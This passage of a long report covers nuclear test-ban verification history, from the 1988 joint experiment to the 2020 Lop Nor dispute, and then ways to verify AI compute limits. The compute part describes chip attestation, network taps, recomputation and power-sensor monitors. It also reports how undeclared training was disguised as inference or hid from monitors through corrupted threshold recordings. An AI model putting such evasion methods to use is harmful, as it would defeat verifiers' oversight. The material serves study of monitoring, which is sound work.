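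Each side could search the other's luggage without restriction. On 17 July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from their test site in crates belonging to three Americans. The State Department called this a misunderstanding. It did not send the three back to Kazakhstan, but the work continued.

On 28 June each side had given the other the yields of five of its past tests, along with seismic and geological data and rock cores. The two sides had promised each other this kind of calibration data in the 1974 protocol. Troy Wade, a senior official in the US Department of Energy, said that his side had never seen Soviet yields before. The Soviets also let American military transport planes fly to Semipalatinsk and allowed the Americans to bring their own drilling rig, so they could drill the cable hole to their own standard.

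### What the instruments recorded

The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, about 616 metres underground. Siegfried Hecker, director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, was in the control room with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists. According to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*, he worried about what would happen to America's nuclear deterrent if the bomb fizzled. The second explosion took place at the Soviet site on 14 September.

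Neither government officially published the yields, but newspapers reported some of them, and seismologists made their own estimates.

| Explosion | On-site measurements | Seismic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | 155 to 163 kilotons (American) | 140 kilotons (Soviet) |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | 115 kilotons (American), 122 (Soviet) | 113 kilotons (Sykes and Ekstrom) |

The Nevada readings embarrassed the American government. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American test above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" and added that distant Soviet stations, which the Americans considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said the explosion had stayed within the limit, and Robinson called it "clearly below" 150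 kilotons.

Robinson could well have been right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125. But American seismologists had made the same argument about Soviet tests estimated at slightly above 150 kilotons, and the administration had not accepted it.

Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P waves and surface waves to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. They used formulas they had before the experiment, so this was a real test of the disputed bias correction. The estimate was 2 per cent below the American on-site figure and 7 per cent below the Soviet one. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings that the Soviets had complied with the treaty.

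The match was closer than their method could guarantee. They gave an uncertainty factor of 1.62 at the 95 per cent level, or a range of about 70 to 183 kilotons. One explosion could not show that seismology would always come so close, but it was strong evidence against a large error in the bias correction. If the uncorrected Nevada formula had been right for Kazakhstan, the on-site instruments would have measured a much larger explosion.

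As a by-product, the experiment produced data for ordinary seismology. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) reported measurements of the explosion from four stations within 750 kilometres.

### The secret yields

The United States kept the official yields secret even though the Soviets already had them. As a result, independent seismologists could not calibrate the site using six Soviet explosions, the one in the experiment and the five from the June exchange.

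The NRDC and a group of lawyers sued the Department of Energy for the data. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC said under oath that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him in July 1989 that the Soviet Union had proposed publishing the results of the experiment and the United States had refused. The former American ambassador to the talks said only that the two sides had never agreed on publication. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up. This account comes from van der Vink and Paine, and Paine's employer was a party to the lawsuit.

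In the meantime, three Soviet specialists published the yields of many older tests. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had confirmed these figures, so Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, looked for a way to check them. He took explosions of known yield elsewhere in the world and adjusted their magnitudes for the rock in Kazakhstan. This gave him

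M = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

Adding the Soviet yields barely changed the formula, which indicated that the yields were nearly correct. He also found that the P-wave correction varied across the Soviet test site, so he divided the site into three areas. One explosion with a known yield could not have calibrated all three.

Sykes then estimated the yields of 66 explosions above 10 kilotons by averaging the estimates from P waves and Lg waves, with an average uncertainty factor of 1.14. This factor measures how well the two kinds of wave agreed, so a shared calibration error could still have shifted all the yields together. But the results were within about 15 per cent of those in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River Test Site* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989), which calibrated the site with a different explosion, a 1965 Soviet test that left a large crater.

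The published evidence therefore supported the main claim in the Office of Technology Assessment's study, that seismologists with good calibration data could measure large Soviet tests about as well as CORRTEX could. The experiment also showed that CORRTEX could work at a Soviet site, since two separate national teams got results within about 6 per cent of each other. But without the official yield of the Nevada explosion, outsiders could not tell whether 140 or 163 kilotons was more accurate.

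### The 1990 protocols and trust

In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge against the Soviet Union. In its report to Congress, it no longer called violations "likely" and instead wrote that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. It did not say that the earlier charge had been wrong. Later that year the two governments completed new verification protocols, which allowed both on-site measurements and seismic stations inside the other country. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September.

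Many participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of a website on cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, also quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist. He remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying he had imagined Soviet people quite differently and could no longer see how the two countries could go to war.

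These memories come from people who were proud of the project, but other evidence suggests that the contacts mattered. The weapons laboratories cooperated for more than 20 years afterward, and veterans at the Russian laboratory in Snezhinsk say thousands of scientists took part.

The two groups of weapons scientists may also have had a common interest. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that the Soviet weapons community welcomed CORRTEX, as some American officials did, because it could relieve the pressure for a complete end to testing. If so, the two groups could cooperate more easily than they would have on a ban that threatened their work.

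The trust between the scientists outlasted the good relations between their governments. In 2013, the US Department of Energy and the Russian nuclear agency Rosatom sent delegations to Nevada for the experiment's 25th anniversary. Both governments were silent on the 30th anniversary, according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. The veterans in Snezhinsk wrote to Hecker instead, asking him to pass their congratulations to the Americans who had taken part.

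## What the seismic projects changed in test-ban politics

When American seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan in July 1986, the Threshold Test Ban still let both superpowers explode weapons of up to 150 kilotons underground. Ten years later neither was testing, and a treaty banning every nuclear explosion was open for signature. Several of the scientists believe their work helped bring this about.

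### From the House vote to the treaty

On 8 August 1986, thirty days after the team set up that station, Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above 1 kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept up the moratorium it had begun a year earlier. The halt never happened, and the Soviet Union resumed testing six months later. Van der Vink and Paine count 62 American underground explosions from 1984 to 1987 and 61 Soviet ones, even though the Soviet Union did not test for 19 of those months.

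The Senate's consent to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 25 September 1990 did not stop any nuclear tests. The Bush administration had told senators it wanted an undefined period of experience with the treaty before considering further limits. The Senate's resolution endorsed both continued testing and negotiations towards a complete ban.

Congress went much further in 1992. In July President Bush tried to head off a strict law by limiting American tests to six a year, for safety and reliability only. Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment anyway in September. It halted American tests until 1 July 1993 and then allowed at most 15 more: up to three for reliability, up to three with Britain, and the rest for safety improvements. After that, testing had to end unless another country was still testing. Van der Vink and Paine give the deadline as 31 December 1996, while some of the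 scientists recall it as October. The Clinton administration decided it needed none of the 15 tests, so the United States has not tested since 1992.

Talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban ended on 9 August 1996 without the consensus that the Geneva conference required. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September, an unusual route for a disarmament treaty, as the physicians' campaign group IPPNW recalls in *30 years later* (2026).

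### The participants' account

*An appreciation*, a tribute to Evgeny Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest case that the Kazakh stations mattered. The Soviet Union, which had resisted inspections in 1963, was now letting American scientists work near its main test site. They argue that this openness revived congressional support for a complete ban, shown first in the House vote and eventually in the 1992 law. Once both countries had stopped testing, diplomats could finish the treaty.

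The project's link to the House vote is the best documented, since Markey used the seismogram in the debate. This shows that supporters of a halt found the data useful, but not how many members changed their minds. Members were also responding to a Soviet moratorium that was by then a year old. The link to the 1992 law is much weaker. The law came six years later, and von Hippel and Cochran write only that Congress acted "ultimately". They had organised the project and were writing to honour the man who made it possible.

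Soviet willingness to accept American instruments was also less new than it looked. In 1979, during earlier talks on a complete ban, the American delegation proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, without waiting for agreement on a wider network. The Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the United States had decided it could not supply the equipment because it had tightened controls on technology after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine use this episode to show that Washington backed away from its own proposal. The episode also suggests that the willingness demonstrated by the Kazakh project had existed, on a smaller scale, before Gorbachev.

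### Other reasons the testing stopped

Gorbachev's moratorium began two months before Velikhov and von Hippel discussed foreign stations, so the project cannot have caused it. The project also could not keep the moratorium going once the United States had refused to join. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that the moratorium's failure changed Soviet priorities. The Soviet government wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe, so its negotiators tried "not to offend" the American administration over testing.

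The final halt to testing in Kazakhstan had local causes. On 12 and 17 February 1989, two underground tests leaked radioactive material, and a cloud drifted over the town of Shagan, about 70 kilometres from the test site. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called a meeting in Alma-Ata, then the Kazakh capital, and 5,000 people came at two days' notice. Voters elected him to the Soviet parliament on a platform that included closing the site. The last test at the site took place that October. Early in 1990 the Soviet government announced that it would move testing to the Arctic over three years, but Boris Yeltsin campaigned for election against testing there too. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990.

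Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site on 29 August 1991, after 456 tests. Kassenova (2011), in *Semipalatinsk*, credits the closure to the thousands of Soviet citizens who had protested in the Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement. They had lived with cancers and blood diseases that they blamed on the tests, and they knew without seismic evidence that the tests were taking place.

By then the Cold War was ending, which removed much of the reason to design new weapons. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, Yeltsin continued it, and France joined in April 1992. But in February 1992 Yeltsin had quietly ordered preparations for two to four Arctic tests in case the moratorium ended. Governments had also discovered an advanced nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was due for renewal in 1995. States without nuclear weapons would probably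 ask what the nuclear powers were giving up in return.

| Step | What joint research contributed | What else was at work |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet moratorium, August 1985 | Nothing, as it came before the project | Gorbachev's foreign policy |
| House vote, August 1986 | Data that supporters used in the debate | A year of Soviet restraint |
| Senate consent, September 1990 | The 1988 joint experiment and the protocols that followed | Better relations, and an administration that ruled out early further limits |
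| Last Soviet test, October 1990 | No known direct effect | Radioactive leaks, Kazakh protests, opposition to Arctic testing |
| American law, September 1992 | Perhaps some of the support in Congress; working stations in the former Soviet Union | Russian and French moratoria, the end of the Cold War, Iraq |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, September 1996 | The seismic network and data centre | The halt in American and Russian testing, the renewal of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons |

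Historians could separate these causes further by comparing how individual members of Congress voted on testing before and after July 1986, and by reading the private papers of those who switched. They could also examine Soviet records of the decisions to stop testing in 1989 and 1990. If the leaders who made those decisions talked about leaks and protests and never mentioned foreign stations, the participants' account would be much less convincing for the Soviet side.

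Good monitoring was not enough to end nuclear testing. By the late 1960s seismologists had reached the monitoring capability that the United States had demanded in 1963, yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing for another two decades. American policy then changed completely between 1990 and 1992, although seismology changed little in those years. Good monitoring may still have been necessary, because Congress would have found it harder to act on other reasons for stopping American tests if it had believed the Soviets could test in secret.

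### Adequate for whom

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that adequate verification is a political settlement. In her view, no measurement can show that a monitoring system is good enough, because supporters and opponents of a treaty weigh the same remaining risk differently. A standard lasts only as long as enough of them, in both countries, accept it.

The Threshold Test Ban fits this description well. Its negotiators knew that designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so they agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision that officials called the "whoops" clause. Nixon and Ford also accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates. The Reagan administration rejected a factor of two, even though measurements had improved and the figure now represented a smaller uncertainty. In 1974 it described the range that would contain 90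 per cent of estimates, while in the 1980s it described the range for 95 per cent. Van der Vink and Paine convert the 1974 figure to about 2.5 on the later convention (a normal distribution gives nearer 2.3).

Barth found that in 1959 the experts had divided by nationality. In the 1980s the argument over the yields of Soviet tests took place within Washington, and van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest there, because the institutions that had to judge whether a test ban could be verified also opposed further limits on testing. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* in 1988 that they hoped an appearance of progress would take momentum away from supporters of a ban.

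Supporters of a test ban also acted tactically. President Carter withdrew the Threshold Test Ban from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead. Just over a third of senators can block a treaty, and his allies feared that opponents would use the vote to attach conditions that ruled out a complete ban. But putting off ratification also delayed the exchange of calibration data that could have settled the argument about Soviet yields.

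Events after 1990 support van der Vink and Paine's main point. The Bush administration still opposed further limits after it had obtained the on-site measurements it wanted. Doubts about monitoring had delayed the treaty, but removing them did not make the administration willing to stop testing.

### The case for testing

Much of what van der Vink and Paine report about their opponents is embarrassing remarks those opponents made. But the opponents also had serious reasons, and the Reagan and Bush administrations said openly that further limits on nuclear testing were against the national interest.

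Weapon designers used tests to learn whether new weapons worked. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told a Senate committee that high-yield tests just before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976 had let U.S. laboratories certify the yields of warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and of the B83 bomb. He assumed that the Soviets had done the same. Supporters of testing also wanted to check that old weapons remained reliable and to make them safer against accidents. Congress partly accepted this argument in the 1992 law, which allowed up to 15 more tests.

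People who think nuclear tests are valuable have good reason to demand strict verification. If a country can learn a great deal from one secret test, a rival that keeps the ban loses a lot by missing it. What a country can learn depends on the size of the explosion. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), explosions below 100 tons of TNT could help with safety tests and with simple, low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a country could pursue better implosion designs and prove compact weapons. The international network cannot reliably identify explosions in much of that range today.

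The same reasoning can favour a ban. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from each new test. American laboratories also now combine supercomputer simulations with experiments that use a small amount of plutonium without starting a nuclear chain reaction. A ban would preserve the American lead in test data unless China alone evaded it.

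### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. Republican opponents argued that it would hold back the modernisation of American weapons and that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected. When the Senate voted in October 1999, the treaty fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it is one of only 22 treaties the Senate has defeated on the floor.

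The network was unfinished then. By 2011 the treaty's preparatory organisation had completed 274 of 337 facilities, and by February 2026 it had certified 307. The Federation of American Scientists' *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier* describes a 2017 Los Alamos National Laboratory review that found "technological and scientific revolutions" in the fields that monitoring depends on.

The network located all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. More than 20 stations registered the first in 2006, and more than 60 registered the second in 2009. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) reports that the area of uncertainty shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100. In October 2024 the network detected two small events in northern Iran, and seismologists confirmed that they were natural.

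None of this improved the treaty's prospects in the Senate. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Republicans gained six Senate seats the next year and he turned to another treaty. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the test ban, and President Biden supported it without pressing for a vote. Senators who worried mainly about modernising American weapons had no reason to change their minds because of better seismometers, and those who worried about very small tests could still point to a gap in detection. But if the ability to catch militarily important cheating had been the decisive issue, twenty-five years of improvement should have won more votes.

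The treaty cannot enter into force until nine particular countries ratify it, though others have continued to do so. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, but Tonga is not one of the nine.

### The event of 22 June 2020

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, according to Lederer. His energy secretary soon said no nuclear explosions were planned, and the United States had not carried one out by late September 2026.

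Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, made the accusation about Lop Nor in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026. He added that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In 2019 the State Department had only expressed concerns about Chinese activity. Liang calls the new charge the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. China said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

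The evidence that officials have made public is a weak signal at one station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, found the same signal but could neither confirm nor refute a test. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion, but an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when the data come from a single good station.

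The treaty organisation's statements changed in emphasis. On the day of the accusation, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion (quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). A reader could take this as clearing China. In a second statement, published on 17 February, Floyd described two very small events whose cause the data could not establish (CTBTO, 2026). The statements are compatible, but the second makes much clearer that the network had not ruled out a small test.

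Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the seismic signal would match an ordinary explosion of perhaps tens of tons. The explosion could have been larger if the bomb was set off in a large cavity, which weakens the signal. According to the National Academy study, a cavity in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and one in salt by as much as 70. China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, so an apparent 20 tons could conceal 400 to 800 tons. This agrees with Dando's estimate that the true yield might have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

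CSIS, an American think tank, found no sign in satellite images of a test on that date, although images from recent years show new construction and at least one new tunnel at the site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's old recordings again with a more sensitive method. The method looks in the noise for shapes similar to the waveform of a known event, and can reveal events about ten times weaker than those the usual method finds. Kitov found 30 candidate events over three days in a large area of western China, where the network's official list had one.

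Twenty of the 30 events fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test, so he did not search for the signal at the time Yeaw gave. No analyst had reviewed the computer's results. His work shows how many small events are missing from the official list, which in that region is complete only above about magnitude 4. He also points out that gas from a test in a hard-rock cavity can escape through cracks and reveal the test, however weak its seismic signal.

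Good monitoring has narrowed the dispute without settling it. In 1959 American experts feared that the Soviet Union could hide a 300-kiloton explosion in a cavity. Dando's largest suggested yield for the 2020 event was about a kiloton. But the signal was consistent with both governments' accounts. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data, so outsiders cannot judge whether his confidence is based on stronger evidence.

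The United States and China have held quiet talks on China's growing arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the United States also set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect nuclear tests in cavities, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). American and Soviet scientists carried out explosions together for a similar purpose in Kazakhstan in 1987.

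A joint experiment with China would now carry personal risks for the scientists. Valerio and McCarthy (2026) report in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* that China has detained Youlin Chen on spying charges since November 2024. Chen is an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests. Edward Markey, now a senator, has taken up his case and calls the detention wrongful.

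## Checking how AI chips are used

Suppose the United States and China each promised not to carry out any undeclared training run above 10^25 operations. No such agreement exists, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a limit on training compute: one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, but a verifier can at least try to count them.

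Each government would declare what AI chips it has, where they are and what they have been running. The other government would then have to check that the declaration is true and lists every chip.

### Counting operations and chip-hours

Take a data centre like the one in the earlier example, with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and run it for 30 days. The uncertain figure is the utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve. At 40 per cent, the total is

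10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days | Compared with a limit of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 × 10^25 | 22% below |
| 38.6% | 1.00 × 10^25 | At the limit |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 4% above |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10^25 | 30% above |

Even a verifier who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates could not tell whether the run was legal if they knew only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent. A treaty could avoid disputes over utilisation by counting every chip as if it ran at full speed. The 10,000 chips would then reach the limit in less than 12 days, and a developer with 40 per cent utilisation could use only 40 per cent of its allowance. Some proposals also limit speed. One sets the maximum at 10^19 operations a second, which is exactly the top speed of this data centre.

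Verifiers could also use compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In this approach, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as many entries as possible. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

In 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. A prohibited run of 10^25 operations needs about 6.9 million at 40 per cent utilisation, so a verifier who confirmed 95 per cent of the month's work could rule out a complete run in that month. Over a year, however, an unconfirmed 8 per cent of the chips' work would be enough for a prohibited run, and for an operator with 100,000 chips, 0.8 per cent would be enough. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip will leave sizeable errors.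 They think such methods will work best in the early years of an agreement, before growing numbers of chips and more efficient training make a small undeclared share dangerous.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Three depend on equipment: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The others depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each complete layer is meant to verify an agreement by itself, and a violator would have to get past all of them. If three layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time, provided their failures were unrelated.

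| Method | What it observes | What it could expose to a rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Layout of the site | Usable now, given access |
| Attestation | Code, data and models that a chip ran | Little, unless the chip's security fails | Limited versions on sale |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or out of the building | Weights and user data, unless the device protects them | Designs and a pilot |
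| Recomputation | Whether a declared result can be reproduced | Code, data and weights, inside a guarded cluster | Parts work; needs machines both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Amount and rhythm of electricity use | Type of work, possibly the model's design | Tests on single chips, and simulations |
| Satellites | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Location and size of data centres | In use, but weak for small sites |
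| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Trade secrets, if questions go too far | Usable early; reliability unclear |

### Inspectors and location checks

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said the world has about 20 million AI chips. He estimated that 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that they were all where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 nuclear inspections a year.

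Fist did not say how many missing chips such a sample might fail to reveal. If each inspection checked one chip at random, at least about 4,600 chips would have to be missing for 10,000 inspections to have a 90 per cent chance of finding that any were missing. At 40 per cent utilisation, 4,600 chips could carry out 10^25 operations in nine weeks.

A verifier can also check a chip's location by sending it a message over the internet and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Fist said that Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, already offers this check. It depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

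### Attestation by the chip

Attestation also depends on a secret key. The chip starts up only with approved basic software, which records what the chip runs and signs the record with the key. A verifier can then confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. The operator does not have to hand over the model, because the record can consist of hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A file's hash changes whenever the file changes.

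Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, explained in the same interview that today's chips often let users prove claims they want to prove. But the promise is that certain work did not take place. To check it, a verifier needs a signed record of everything the chip ran, and the operator must be unable to delete anything from that record. Baker and colleagues outline a way to do this, but they doubt that current chips or the next generation could withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024.

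Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware fault after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The verifier may also distrust the supplier. China would have to rely on security features from American companies, and the United States on features from Huawei.

### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. Baker and colleagues see advantages in separate devices like this because both governments can examine them in advance and engineers can add some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic so that a verifier can later check it against the operator's declaration.

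Taps could capture everything that chips send one another only if manufacturers redesigned connections that are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to share the key.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest using the network to limit what the chips can do. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a model that answers questions only has to send out text. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still run a model, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This would require physical access, monitoring and only small changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not need to see any code.

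### Recomputation step by step

In recomputation, the verifier repeats part of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result. A check of a training run could go like this:

1. During the run, the operator regularly saves the state of the model, along with the code, data and settings for the next stretch of training. The operator gives the verifier hashes of these files, so any later change will show.
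2. The verifier checks that the files are consistent with the traffic that the network taps recorded.
3. The verifier picks some stretches of the run at random.
4. The operator brings the files for those stretches to a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier provides and secures the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves the building.
5. The cluster checks the hashes, loads the saved state and repeats the training.
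6. Software compares the new result with the recorded one and reports only whether they match.

The sample can be small, even for a long run. If 1 per cent of the stretches were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch, whatever the run's length.

Even honest reruns often give slightly different numbers, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many processing units, and the order of addition can depend on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. In training, each step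 starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow, which is a good reason to repeat short stretches from a saved state.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol in which the hashes of recorded data must match exactly but the recomputed numbers may differ slightly. Testers could set the tolerance by repeating honest work many times on all the permitted chips and software and measuring how much the results vary. If 99 per cent of honest reruns fall within the tolerance, a check of 1,000 honest stretches will still produce about ten mismatches, so the two sides need to agree on how to examine them. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but makes it easier to pass off false results. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to invent results that pass a partial rerun, and they list tests against this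 among the unsolved problems.

A verifier may not need a tolerance when checking inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that Nvidia chips can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if the operator records the chip type, the weights, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. With most software, the operator also has to record how many requests the chips handled together. The method excludes software that uses certain operations in which the order of addition can vary. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check a sample, however much inference the operator ran. The method could confirm that chip-hours declared as inference were used for inference, but it does not verify training directly.

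An exact match doesn't rule out that the chips also did other work. To find out, the verifier needs to measure all of the chips' activity.

### What power use reveals

All computation uses electricity, and a verifier can measure the current with a sensor that the operator's software does not control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's weights.

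They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

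A verifier cannot anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognise declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson scored each five-second stretch of separate recordings of declared work for how unusual it was, and set the threshold at the score that only the top 5 per cent exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when several stretches close together exceeded this threshold. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

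These results are excellent for one chip. But 10,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and the chip ran inference for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest.

In two of Kimpson's trials, the monitor failed because of what was in the recordings used to set its threshold. In one, the recordings included a kind of declared work that the monitor had not learned. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor gave no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. A verifier could have discovered this fault by running known training, because the monitor missed that too. In the other trial, Kimpson added training to the threshold recordings. When it made up about 5 per cent of them, the monitor no longer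 detected the best-hidden training but still caught ordinary training, so the same check would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the operator makes the reference recordings.

One power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than one for every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, and small experiments suggested that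 the disguise would require 93 to 267 per cent more compute. Nobody has yet confirmed these figures with measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy E that a chip uses into three parts:

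E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones. The average energy per operation is r₁ for declared operations and r₂ for hidden ones, and E₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as idling and cooling. The verifier measures only the total energy, E. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the format in which the chip stores numbers, and by a factor of almost 2 with the values of those numbers. The same total energy could therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

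The table shows how much hidden work the verifier cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's full capacity, and then applies that share to the 10,000-chip data centre over 30 days.

| What the verifier knows | Share of capacity | For 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
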